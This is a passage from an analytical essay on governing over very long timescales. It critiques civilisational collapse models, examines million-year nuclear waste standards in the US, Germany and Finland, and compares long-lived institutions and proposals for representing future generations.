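Late action sometimes prevents collapse. In one run headed for collapse, cutting extraction by 44% was not enough, but sharply cutting consumption at the same moment as well led to a stable population. Starting slightly later would have failed. Badoual and colleagues also tested permanent damage to nature's capacity. In their abstract they call the resulting collapse inevitable, but in their runs a society with modest consumption died out only when the damage was about three times as severe as the level that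 destroyed a more fragile society.

These results show which quantities matter, but time in the model has no units and its parameters do not describe any real society. Even a good fit to history would be weak evidence that the model is right. For example, a two-variable model that James Brander and Scott Taylor built in 1998 reproduced a population crash on Easter Island that probably never happened.

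### The deforestation model

Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, gave civilisation less than a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophic collapse, even on their most optimistic estimate. Their model uses equations from a study of Easter Island. The population grows towards a ceiling proportional to the remaining forest, and each person clears forest at a constant rate. They treat collapse as irreversible once the population peaks.

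Bologna and Aquino simulate technology growing in random bursts and pauses. They count the runs in which civilisation succeeds, meaning that its energy use reaches the Sun's entire output, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, before the population peaks.

The 10% figure depends on implausible assumptions. Energy use would have to double every two years during the bursts, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, whereas it grew by 1.7% in 2025. Stopping deforestation also does not require the Sun's whole output. The model overstates forest loss too, because it uses gross clearing of about 190,000 square kilometres a year. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the recent net loss, after regrowth and planting, at about 41,000 square kilometres a year. At that rate the forests would last about 1,000 years, not the 100 to 200 that Bologna and Aquino suggest.

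The version they consider most realistic allows 170 people per square kilometre of forest. With 40 million square kilometres left, the population could never exceed 6.8 billion, yet they give the actual population as 7.5 billion. The 10% figure is therefore not evidence about the real chance of collapse. The model does illustrate the danger that people may use up a slowly renewing resource before they find a replacement.

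### Ten futures over 1,000 years

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, model civilisations that can collapse more than once. Each year a civilisation gains some technology and uses up a fixed amount of its resources. It collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some technology, lies dormant for a set number of years and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

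Blanco and colleagues ran ten imagined futures 200 times each, with small random variations, and measured the share of 1,000 years in which the civilisation was active. That share ranged from 38% to 100%. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Two never collapsed, because the researchers had assumed that the civilisations in them used up no resources and faced no disasters.

A future called "Ouroboros", after the snake that eats its own tail, shows how the model works. Civilisation starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it restarts with 35% of the original stock, which lasts about 215 years. By the year 1000 it has been active for about 86% of the time, close to the 87% average in the simulations. If the later cycle kept repeating for a million years, the share would fall to about 75%, because the large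 first stock would barely affect the average.

"Living with the Land" had the lowest score, 38%. Blanco and colleagues describe it as a low-impact society, yet they gave it the fastest depletion of all ten, 2.5 units a year, and let it recover only 10% of its stock after each collapse. Over a million years it would be active about 19% of the time. The score reflects those numbers and is not evidence about whether simple societies last.

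Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters are assumed rather than observed. When they varied each parameter in turn, the rate of depletion and the share of resources recovered after a collapse usually had the largest effects, and the dormant period had a smaller one. In the one future most exposed to disasters, the disaster rate mattered most. Small changes near a threshold could move a civilisation from mostly dormant to mostly active. This ranking of parameters depends partly on the ranges they tested, which were 25-fold for depletion and eightfold for recovery.

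Depletion also matters in HANDY and World3, which makes its importance more credible than if it appeared in only one model. Recovery plausibly matters too, since coal seams and rich ores do not grow back between collapses. But every collapse in Blanco and colleagues' model leaves survivors who can rebuild, so the model cannot estimate the chance of extinction.

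## The record of institutions built for the long term

Models such as World3 and HANDY do not include parliaments, courts or regulators, so evidence on whether people can look after something for many centuries has to come from real organisations. The easiest to study are those that still exist, but their survival may be due to luck. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, traced its history to 578 and stayed independent until 2006. If a million firms each had a 1% chance of closing every year, however well they were run, about one would still be open after 1,400 years.

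In 2015 Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found that about half of US listed companies vanish every ten years, through failure or merger, whatever their age. A company with those odds would almost certainly not last 1,400 years, as Kongō Gumi did, so Kongō Gumi probably faced lower risks than most firms. Its history alone cannot show why. To test an explanation, researchers would need to find firms that had the supposedly protective feature and closed anyway, but few of those left records. Institutions that governments abolished therefore deserve as much attention as those that survived.

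### The million-year standard for Yucca Mountain

Nuclear waste is the most useful case, because some countries' laws on it already cover a million years. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, so about a thousandth is left after 240,000 years. It also contains neptunium-237, more than 70% of which will remain after a million years. Containers may corrode long before then, so people living near a repository could get the highest radiation doses hundreds of thousands of years from now.

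In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, as the only site to study for the country's spent nuclear fuel. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a safety standard based on a hypothetical person living about 18 kilometres from the waste, with the habits of today's residents. It limited that person's radiation dose to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years, compared with the roughly 300 millirem a year that Americans get from natural sources. The Department of Energy had to calculate the dose for later periods, but no limit applied.

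Congress had ordered EPA to base the standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years. It judged that the site's geology was predictable for about a million years, and recommended applying the limit whenever the risk peaked. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2004), struck down the 10,000-year period. The judges said that EPA could have adjusted the Academy's advice for policy reasons but could not reject it outright.

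The million-year period therefore entered US law because Congress had required an agency to follow scientific advice, not because legislators had debated their duties to distant generations. People in the distant future had no part in the case either. The court let the environmental groups sue because one of their members lived 18 miles from the mountain, even though a leak might take thousands of years to reach his town.

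EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) set two limits. The last column of the table assumes 70 years of exposure at the limit and a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 100,000 millirem, the usual rough figure.

| Time after closure | Yearly limit | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 millirem | 1 in 1,900 |
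| 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirem | 1 in 290 |

EPA relaxed the later limit because dose projections become less certain with time. To measure how much, its analysts modelled a hypothetical repository that just met the 15-millirem limit at 10,000 years, then projected its doses up to their peak. The spread between low and high estimates grew about a hundredfold. EPA concluded that analysts could not use a model to distinguish 15 millirem from a somewhat higher dose so far ahead.

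Greater uncertainty makes a strict limit harder to test, but it could equally justify a wider safety margin. EPA's better argument is that 100 millirem is the international limit for public exposure today. But that limit covers all regulated sources together, so the rule would let one site expose someone in the distant future to as much radiation as all those sources combined may today. The final rule was still much stricter than EPA's 2005 proposal of 350 millirem.

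EPA had also proposed comparing the limit with the median of many simulated doses, but it switched to the average, which a few very high doses can raise. If five simulations gave doses of 1, 1, 2, 6 and 90 millirem, the median would be 2 and the average 20.

Even EPA's looser limit gives distant people far more weight than most economic analysis does. EPA relaxed its limit only about sevenfold, whereas a harm 10,000 years away counts for almost nothing even at Stern's low discount rate.

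The Department of Energy applied for a licence for the Yucca Mountain repository in June 2008. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) added the dose limit for the period after 10,000 years to its licensing rules. The Obama administration then halted the project. The department resumed its search for a permanent solution in January 2026 (Camacho, *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution*, 2026). In July it chose five states as possible hosts for waste and fuel facilities (Nuclear News, *Five states named Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus finalists*, 2026). Nevada was not among them, and its senators want to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. The United States still has no repository to which it can apply its million-year standard.

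### Germany's search and Finland's repository

Germany's site-selection law for nuclear waste, which the Bundestag (2013) passed, requires the "best possible safety" for a million years. The current version, published on the government's legal website, Gesetze im Internet, also requires that the waste be recoverable for 500 years after the repository closes. Recovery would let later generations correct a mistake or use the material, but designers must keep the waste within reach for that period.

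German law aimed to have a site for the country's nuclear waste chosen by 2031. In October 2026 the search company ruled out five of the 16 states, and ntv's *Gebiete für Atommüll-Endlager deutlich eingegrenzt* (2026) gives 2050 as the target date for choosing a site. About 5% of Germany's land remains under consideration, according to ZDFheute's *Atommüll* (2026). SRzG (2025), a foundation for the rights of future generations, cites an estimate of 2066 to 2094. The foundation wants a faster search to protect people alive now, because waste stored at the surface is more exposed to air crashes, terrorism and war than waste in a deep mine.

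Finland is much further ahead. On 22 October 2026, its government granted the company Posiva an operating licence for the Onkalo repository, the world's first for spent fuel. Posiva plans to put about 3,300 canisters, holding up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, about 430 metres down in bedrock 1.9 billion years old. It expects to finish in the 2120s, then fill the tunnels and hand responsibility to the state.

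Posiva has not yet buried any fuel at Onkalo. In August 2026 it drilled the first hole for a canister, and its chief executive still hoped to be ready by the end of the year, according to ANS's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). The company gave no starting date after getting the licence. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, must first inspect the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva must also submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years.

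### How engineers argue for a million years of safety

A safety case is the argument, with supporting calculations, that a nuclear waste repository will protect people. It starts with a list of whatever could affect the waste, such as corrosion, earthquakes, ice sheets and drilling. EPA's rules allow the analysis to leave out any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. An event at that cut-off has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over 10,000 years, but a 1% chance over a million. Several events could each fall just below the cut-off and together add up to a noticeable risk.

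Analysts assessing the safety of a nuclear waste repository sort its possible futures by likelihood. Germany's safety ordinance, quoted in gesetze.legal's *§ 3 EndlSiAnfV*, separates expected developments from possible but less likely departures. Analysts can also study hypothetical events they consider practically impossible, to test how well the design would hold up. They treat accidental drilling by future people separately, because nobody can estimate how likely it is.

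For each possible future, a computer model simulates how water reaches the waste container and how the escaping radioactive atoms then move through clay and rock to someone's well. The Finnish and German designs use several barriers, so that one can fail without releasing much radioactive material. At Onkalo, the Finnish site, these are a sealed canister of iron and copper, a layer of clay that swells when wet, clay in the tunnels, and the surrounding rock.

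Scientists can't check the model against a million years of observations, so they look for natural comparisons. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon sustained natural nuclear reactions. Most of the plutonium they produced stayed close to where it formed until it decayed. This is good evidence that some rocks can hold such material for a very long time, but not of how a manufactured canister will behave.

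The sharpest dispute has been over the copper canisters. In Sweden, which plans a repository similar to Finland's, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported from 2007 onwards that copper could corrode even in water without oxygen. The safety case had treated that corrosion as negligible. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository until the company had resolved doubts about the copper, while the radiation regulator recommended approval. The government approved it in 2022.

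World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that Finland's regulator, STUK, also found uncertainties whose effect on long-term safety it still had to analyse, and that its deadline moved from the end of 2023 to June 2026. Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* reports that by the time STUK endorsed the facility in August, it and outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on supervision and review since 2000. This was unusually thorough, but the facility's long-term safety is still a projection, so it is sensible to require later reviews.

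### Why designers rely on rock

The Academy thought that scientists could predict the rock at Yucca Mountain for a million years, but human activity for only decades or, at most, a few centuries. EPA therefore told the Department of Energy to let the climate vary in its calculations but hold society and technology constant. The dose limits test how well the mountain and the containers would protect a person with present-day habits.

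Designers of nuclear waste repositories avoid relying on guards and monitoring over the long term. In 1995 a committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, recommended deep burial over stores that need surveillance. It warned that "future societies whose structural stability should not be presumed" might neglect the stores. Rules for some American repositories let engineers count on guards and maintenance for no more than 100 years after closure. That limit is prudent, given how often states have fallen.

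Critics of deep burial propose "rolling stewardship", in which each generation monitors the radioactive waste, repackages it and trains the next. This would make mistakes easier to find. Between 1967 and 1978, German workers put about 126,000 drums of waste into Asse, a disused salt mine. Water later leaked in, and in 2013 parliament ordered the removal of the drums. But if stewardship lapsed for even a century, the containers might go unrepaired, and over a million years a lapse is almost certain. Burial seems better in the long run, provided people can still recover the waste during the early decades, when they are most likely to discover errors.

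Burial greatly shortens the time institutions have to work, but does not remove the need for them. Finland set its timetable in 1983 and expects to close Onkalo in the 2120s, about 140 years later. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, listed "the stability of the society" among the conditions that made the licence possible. Accidents can also happen while a repository is open. In 2014 a drum burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository for military waste in New Mexico, after workers had packed it with an unsuitable cat litter. The plant had been open for 15 years, and the radiation release closed it for nearly three.

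### Markers and records

Burying nuclear waste in rock does not stop people from later drilling into it. In the early 1980s a US government task force considered how to warn people 10,000 years ahead. One adviser, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, proposed an "atomic priesthood" that would pass on the warning through rituals and legends. In 1993 Sandia National Laboratories published designs by two teams of experts for a waste repository in New Mexico, including fields of giant stone spikes. The Department of Energy later planned an earth bank, granite monuments and buried rooms with messages in seven languages.

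The department also asked EPA to assume that markers and records would prevent about 99% of accidental drilling there for 700 years. EPA refused when it approved the repository in 1998.

Warnings can fail because people do not understand them, do not believe them, or take them as a sign of treasure. Egypt's pyramids made royal tombs easy to find, and robbers emptied them. On Japan's north-east coast, people put up hundreds of stones after past tsunamis. One in the hamlet of Aneyoshi warns people not to build below it. The residents obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped below their houses. Elsewhere, people had built on low ground despite older stones. Aneyoshi's warning had to last less than 80 years, and families there still remembered the disaster that prompted it.

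A Nuclear Energy Agency project on records and memory, which ran from 2011 to 2018, recommended several overlapping methods, such as markers, archives in different places, and a short summary that non-specialists could read. Finland's licence applies part of this idea by requiring Posiva to preserve essential data for the state. Copies in many places are a better safeguard than one monument, but they too depend on people who can read them, and scholars could not read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years.

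### Bodies that speak for future generations

Some governments have created offices to represent people who cannot yet vote. The table compares four of them.

| Body | Main powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Could demand information and time to comment on bills | No new commissioner after 2006; parliament repealed the law in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Could investigate complaints and call for a halt to harmful decisions | Became a deputy in a general ombudsman's office in 2012, with fewer powers |
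| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Replies to a government report on the future in each parliamentary term | Permanent since 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Makes recommendations that public bodies must answer | Still operating |

The two bodies that could most easily obstruct a government, in Israel and Hungary, lost their independence within ten years, while the two that mainly advise have survived. Some Israeli legislators complained about the commission's cost and interference. Hungary's government, which had a large majority, changed its body as part of a wider reorganisation. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because politicians have little reason to abolish a body that cannot stop them.

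An institution's survival is also a poor measure of its success. Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found in 2020 that the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future gave its members room to discuss distant problems but had little direct effect on legislation. Finland's most far-reaching project, the Onkalo nuclear waste repository, came instead from ordinary ministries, a regulator and two power companies legally required to deal with their own waste.

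Wales has the strongest law of this kind, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. In 2019 the first minister cancelled a motorway across wetlands near Newport, which the commissioner had opposed. The law's supporters often cite this decision, but the first minister gave cost as a main reason, and the planning inspector had found the road compatible with the law. That same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the law against a school closure, calling it "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales concluded that the law was not driving the intended system-wide change. It has probably changed how officials explain their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

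United Nations member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It only takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy, and governments will review progress in 2028. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice went further, advising that fairness between generations should guide the interpretation of states' climate obligations.

The European Commission made a commissioner responsible for "intergenerational fairness" in December 2024. In 2025 it brought together about 150 randomly chosen citizens to advise on a strategy planned for 2026. The strategy's value will depend on whether it requires officials to change anything, which is where the Welsh law has been weakest.

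### Organisations that have lasted for centuries

Some of the oldest organisations have lasted far longer than any future-generations office. The dates for the religious bodies are approximate.

| Organisation or practice | Duration | Share of a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhist monastic order | 2,400 years | 0.24% |
| Catholic Church | 1,950 years | 0.20% |
| Kongō Gumi, 578–2006 | 1,430 years | 0.14% |
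| Rebuilding of the Ise shrine, since 690 | 1,340 years | 0.13% |
| Rijnland water board, since 1255 | 770 years | 0.08% |

Religious bodies outlive governments partly because their members share a purpose that does not depend on a ruler or a market. In a 2010 study of Benedictine abbeys in southern Germany and Switzerland, including those that had closed, Katja Rost and colleagues found that the abbeys had lasted almost 500 years on average. Only about a quarter closed because of bad management, and many of the others fell to war or to states that seized their property. The researchers attributed the abbeys' longevity to shared values, elected abbots and inspections by other abbeys. Even with a 1 in 500 risk of closing each year, an abbey would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 10,000 years.

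Dutch water boards have maintained dykes and drained land since the Middle Ages. The people they protect pay for them and elect most of their members. The Netherlands had about 2,600 boards in 1950 and has 21 now, so the work continued largely because boards merged. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared long-lasting local systems for sharing water, forests and fisheries with others that failed. The successful ones usually had clear boundaries, rules that users helped to make, monitoring, and penalties that began small. Her comparison is stronger evidence than any single success, but it covers groups managing resources they use themselves. Such users notice a problem like a broken dyke within days, so her findings may not apply to a waste repository, where the people who would suffer from a leak may not yet exist.

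Family firms often end when the heirs are unwilling or incompetent. Japanese owners have long dealt with this by adopting a capable adult, often a son-in-law. In 2013 Vikas Mehrotra and colleagues found that listed Japanese firms run by adopted heirs performed better than those run by sons by birth. Adoption helps explain why Japan has so many old companies, but it did not save Kongō Gumi, which built up heavy debts after Japan's property bubble and became part of a larger company.

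At Ise, priests and carpenters rebuild Japan's most important Shinto shrine every 20 years on an adjacent plot. The usual explanation for the tradition's survival is that carpenters can learn the work when young and teach it later. Rebuilding also removes the need for durable materials. Yet civil war interrupted the practice for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and people could resume it because the shrine and its priests had survived, along with related building skills elsewhere. A million years on this schedule would take 50,000 rebuildings, and there have been 62 so far.

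### Climate treaties

Climate policy has a much shorter horizon than waste policy, although carbon dioxide will also affect people for hundreds of thousands of years. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C and to balance emissions with removals in the second half of this century. The temperature goal has no end date, but scientists usually test policies against it only up to 2100. The latest national pledges mostly run only to 2035.

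Sea level will keep rising for millennia, so most of the rise will come after those dates, and no treaty limits how much of it present emissions may cause. In 2016 Peter Clark and colleagues argued that policy should consider the next ten millennia, because decisions made in this century will largely determine the outcome. Christopher Lyon and colleagues made a similar case in 2022 for projecting climate effects beyond 2100.

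The difference from nuclear waste comes mainly from who has to act. A repository has one operator, which must convince a regulator before it buries anything. Carbon dioxide comes from billions of people and nearly 200 countries, and no regulator can withhold permission from all of them. A short timetable also has advantages, since it is easier to hold a government to a target for 2035 than to one for the year 12,000. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relied on cuts with set dates and on frequent revisions. But substitutes were fairly cheap, and the ozone layer should largely recover within decades of the cuts.

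Governments would also have to keep to any temperature limit set for the next 10,000 years. A country can leave the Paris Agreement one year after giving notice. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

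## Proposals for governing over a million years

Several writers have designed institutions that would look much further ahead than climate treaties do. The designs differ in who would decide, what powers the decision-makers would have, what would prompt them to act, and how the institution would outlast its founders. No government has adopted any of the designs in full, so the fairest comparison is to work out what each would do about the same problem.

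### A ten-metre rise

The low end of the IPCC's range for 3 °C of warming is a sea-level rise of ten metres over the next 10,000 years. In 2007 Gordon McGranahan and colleagues estimated that coastal land less than ten metres above the sea makes up about 2% of the world's land and held about 10% of its people.

*The multimillennial sea-level commitment of global warming* estimates that sea level will rise about 2.3 metres within 2,000 years for each degree of warming. At 2.8 °C, more than six of the ten metres of rise over 10,000 years would come in the first 2,000. The rise would be roughly 5 centimetres after ten years, half a metre to a metre after 100 years, and three or four metres after 1,000.

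The ice may not follow that timetable. *West Antarctic Meltwater can Prevent an AMOC Collapse* (2025) cites estimates of 1,000 to 15,000 years for the Greenland ice sheet to collapse and 500 to 13,000 years for the West Antarctic one. In *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties*, Antarctica alone adds between 0.7 and 6 metres to sea level by 2300, though under a very high emissions scenario that modellers have since dropped. ICCI's *High Emissions May Result in 40m Committed Sea-level Rise from Antarctica* (2024), from a group that campaigns on melting ice, reports a study finding that even low emissions could lock in up to 6 metres from Antarctica over thousands of years.

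The IPCC projects sea-level rise over 2,000 and 10,000 years for different levels of peak warming, which depends mostly on emissions in the next century or two. People alive in that period will largely determine how high the sea rises, and later generations will have to decide where to build.

### Tonn's thousand-year plans

Tonn wants governments to write plans that cover at least 1,000 years and 14 subjects, including energy, fresh water, settlement, biodiversity and the preservation of scientific knowledge. Planners would coordinate these subjects so that people settled where the land and water could support them. Tonn thinks at least 20% of American workers could end up in jobs that directly support such aims.

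The combined risk of extinction from all causes would trigger spending. Tonn doubts that many single hazards could kill everyone, and worries more about unlikely sequences of them, which assessing one hazard at a time would miss. In *Anticipation, sustainability, futures and human extinction*, Tonn (2021) argues that this long-range policy should be permanent and should override everyday policy in times of great peril. The institutions he proposes include national bodies that look ahead, an international panel on what people owe to later generations, and a World Court of Generations. The court has won little support from governments.

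A joint assessment suits environmental risk, because most of the danger is indirect. The trigger is a weaker idea, because the risk would always be above the threshold. Tonn's example of a threshold is a 1 in 10 billion risk of extinction, above which people would spend more and below which they could spend less. Ord estimates that natural hazards alone pose a yearly risk of about one in a million, which is 10,000 times the threshold even if Tonn meant a yearly figure. The trigger therefore wouldn't help governments decide when to do more.

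The rising sea would not set off the alarm by itself either, since it threatens cities and farmland far more than the species. The plan would do better. Tonn points out that rising seas may look manageable over 50 years, whereas large parts of Bangladesh would disappear within 1,000 if warming continued. Planners could start steering new building to higher ground within a decade. If their successors redrew the plan every century, it would always look at least 900 years ahead. That is long enough for siting a city but too short for judging emissions, because more than half of the ten metres would come after the period the first plan covers.

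Tonn also admits that nobody knows which kind of government could carry out such plans. He suggests testing 100 political systems 100 times each, for 300 years at a time. If about 200 countries each ran one experiment at a time, the programme would take 15,000 years, but he thinks humanity has at most 1,000 years to become sustainable. He therefore wants to begin with some new models and stop the experiments that fail. He does not explain who would have the right to stop a government.

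### John and MacAskill's reforms

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill argue that governments neglect the future because officials lack information about it, care more about people they know, and face elections every few years. Their four main reforms address different parts of this problem.

| Reform | Who decides | Power | Trigger | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
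| Research institutes | Experts, perhaps selected by professional associations | Public reports, perhaps with a right to a reply from parliament | Their own agenda | A standing, very broad mandate |
| Futures assemblies | 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens | Advice only | Their own agenda | New members about every two years |
| Posterity impact statements | Legislators proposing a law | Embarrassment, or an insurance premium to cover expected damage | A bill with significant effects beyond two to four years | Each new bill |
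| Upper house for future generations | Randomly selected citizens, some of them experts | Veto over laws | Every bill | Pensions that depend on later results |

John and MacAskill would introduce the first three now and leave the upper house for later decades or centuries. They think a powerful body would not yet survive a change of government, as was the case in Israel and Hungary.

Impact statements work only if they look far enough ahead. John and MacAskill cite a British bill from 2020 that would have required assessments covering at least 25 years. At the present rate the sea rises by only about 11 centimetres in that time, so John and MacAskill are right to want an open-ended period. But even an open-ended statement could mislead, because it would cover one bill at a time. The sea eventually rises by about 2.3 metres per degree of warming, so a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds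 about a millimetre, and hardly any legislator would reject a bill over that. The 2,800 billion tonnes that current policy would add by 2100 would eventually raise the sea by about three metres. Each bill's impact would therefore need to count against a limit shared by all bills.

The upper house could refuse any law that broke the limit. Its members would receive pensions decades later, based on how well the house had met its targets or how a later house judged its work. Under the second method, a member in 2050 would want the approval of the house of 2080, whose members would want the approval of the house of 2110. John and MacAskill hope that this chain would make each house consider the very distant future. But if each house passed on 90% of the pressure it felt, about a third would remain after 300 years and 3% after 1,000. Members might also learn to please the next house without helping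 later generations.

### The tail risk treaty

Kemp and colleagues propose a "tail risk treaty", under which governments would agree in advance to stronger commitments that take effect when early-warning signs of abrupt climate change appear. Governments would then not have to start negotiating in a crisis, when each country would already know what it stood to lose. The idea is only a sketch, and governments would still have to choose the signs and decide who certifies that they have appeared.

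False alarms would be a problem. If scientists monitored 16 parts of the climate system and each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every year, the chance of at least one within a decade would be 80%. A treaty that demanded drastic action each time would soon lose its members, so the first alarm should probably trigger a modest response, such as more measurement.

The warning must also come early enough for the response to work. Replacing an energy system takes decades, and the Atlantic overturning circulation might take only about 50 years to collapse. Ice sheets allow more time. Nils Bochow and colleagues found in 2023 that Greenland could avoid most of its ice loss even after passing its threshold if people brought warming back below 1.5 °C within a few centuries. A treaty could require countries to remove enough carbon from the air to do that, but tightening it would not save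 the ice sheet once millennia of warming had melted it.

Kemp and colleagues also called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, but when governments settled the panel's current programme in January 2024, they kept a special report on cities and added no others. The outline of the next main assessment includes a chapter on abrupt change, unlikely high-impact events and tipping points. It is in the physical science volume, so it may help with choosing warning signs but will not cover how famine, war and political breakdown might combine.

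### The Long Reflection

Ord's Long Reflection would be a worldwide conversation about what humanity should aim for. It would begin once people had made themselves reasonably safe, and they would avoid irreversible choices until it ended. Ord gives it no governing body and no power to enforce its conclusions, and it would continue only as long as people taught their children to take part.

People will decide during this century or the next whether to let an ice sheet melt irreversibly, even if they have not finished the long reflection that Ord proposes. The reflection could still help with the values involved, such as how much comfort people should give up now to protect coastlines in the far future. It would fail if even one powerful country refused to wait, because that country could make an irreversible choice for everyone. Preventing this would take enforcement, which Ord's proposal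 lacks.

| Proposal | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonn's plans | Map the land at risk | Steer new cities uphill | Redraw the plan about ten times | Depends on some 100 renewals |
| John and MacAskill's reforms | Publicise the eventual rise | Block laws that exceed a limit | Pension incentives have faded | Little effect |
| Tail risk treaty | Dormant unless warning signs appear | Force faster cuts and carbon removal | Help cool the planet to save remaining ice | Nothing left to tighten |
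| Long Reflection | Little effect | Debate what coasts are worth | Perhaps agree on aims | Conclusions may still guide people |

All four proposals would do the most about the sea in the first few centuries. This is less of a weakness than it seems, because emissions in those centuries determine most of the outcome.

### Binding successors and letting them correct mistakes

Tonn thinks it unacceptable for a country to reverse long-term policies whenever its government changes. The political scientist Tremmel, in *Research Highlights*, describes two worries about constitutions that last across generations. One concerns sovereignty, since living people must obey rules they did not choose. The other is that they forgo welfare if they cannot improve those rules.

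Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years. A rule on that schedule would need about 526 renewals in 10,000 years. If each had a 99% chance of success, the rule would have about a 1 in 200 chance of lasting the whole period.

Permanent rules also carry dangers, because the people writing them cannot be sure that what they protect deserves it. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. West Germany's constitution of 1949 used the same device to protect human dignity and democracy, which did deserve it.

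A rule that people can restore after a lapse avoids part of this dilemma. Suppose a rule has a 1% chance of lapsing at each review, and a lapsed rule has a 10% chance of returning at each later review. In the long run, the rule would be in force about 91% of the time, although an average lapse would last 190 years.

Whether that is good enough depends on the harm done in the gap. If people forgot for 190 years not to build on low ground, they would lose some buildings and then learn again. If they forgot to limit emissions for 190 years and emitted at today's rate, they would raise the sea by roughly eight metres, which no later vote could reverse. It therefore makes sense to entrench a few limits on irreversible damage firmly and leave almost everything else easy to change.

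### Who would hold the power

Interest groups would have reason to seek control of any body strong enough to protect the distant future. A company that builds sea walls and a landowner on a flood plain could both claim to speak for the people of 2300, who could not contradict them. Targets could also encourage harmful choices. A legislative house whose members' pensions depended on the global temperature could meet its target by spraying particles into the stratosphere, leaving its successors at risk of sudden warming if the spraying stopped. John and MacAskill propose setting targets with an independent institute and revising them regularly, but this would help only as long as the institute stayed independent.

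In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp argue that a small field with unusual moral views should not set policy for everyone, and that governments could use talk of extinction to justify exceptional powers. They have reason to worry about such powers, since Bostrom has considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against very destructive technologies. Cremer and Kemp want wider public deliberation over which risks to reduce, how to reduce them and what sacrifices to accept.

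Defenders can reply that a democracy of living voters is not neutral either. When Tonn and his colleagues asked almost 600 people, most of them highly educated, how many years "the future" meant to them, the median answer was ten. Voters who looked only ten years ahead would consider only 5 of the 1,000 centimetres of sea-level rise. Tonn proposes extending the human lifespan to at least 150 to 200 years, so that people would live to see the results of their choices. That might make them look further ahead, but rulers would also live longer and their opinions would persist.

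Futures assemblies answer Cremer and Kemp's democratic criticism better than a longer lifespan would, because ordinary citizens would deliberate and could only advise. The upper house answers it less well, because voters could not remove its members, who could veto laws. A lower house with equal powers would stop the upper house from governing alone, but the two could block each other for decades while emissions continued. The criticism seems right on its main point for environmental risks. The damage builds up over decades, leaving time to debate and vote, so emergency powers are hard to justify.

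None of these bodies could ask future people for their consent. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, defends offices for future generations, which would form a fourth branch beside parliament, government and courts. He considers the objections that future people do not exist, that present policies determine who they will be, and that nobody knows what they will want. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, write that governments neglect future people partly because it is hard to identify their exact interests.

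Guardians for future generations would resemble the guardians courts already appoint for babies, who cannot consent or state their wishes. A baby's guardian needs to know only that the child will require food, shelter and health. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a child can grow up and complain to the guardian, which distant generations could not do. Guardians could also easily misjudge what distant people would want. Someone in the year 12,000 who had always lived beside a sea ten metres higher might not miss the old coast. The heaviest losses would fall on the generations who had to move, starting with people alive now.

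### Detailed plans or open options

A European who wrote a plan in 1026 for the next thousand years would not have known about the Americas, germs, engines or electricity. Most of the plan would have been useless, though advice to keep the soil fertile would have held up. A similar plan written now would probably be no more useful.

Some proposals favour protecting future generations' choices over prescribing them. *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* describes care for the Earth as a trust, in which each generation benefits from the planet and must look after it for the next. Johar goes further in *Civilizational Optionality*, arguing that survival and stability are only part of the aim, which should be to preserve and expand the range of possible futures.

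But nobody can keep every option open. Coal burned now can't be burned later, and leaving it in the ground limits what people can build now. Johar's principle does not rank such losses. A usable version would give priority to preserving what later people could not recreate. This would favour stopping carbon emissions, because emitting raises sea levels for thousands of years, while people can reverse a decision to stop at any time.

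Long projections can still help planners see which options are closing. Tonn gives the example of rainforests, where a yearly loss can look minor until someone adds it up over 1,000 years. Planners can do that sum without knowing how people will live in the year 3000.

### Murphy's objection

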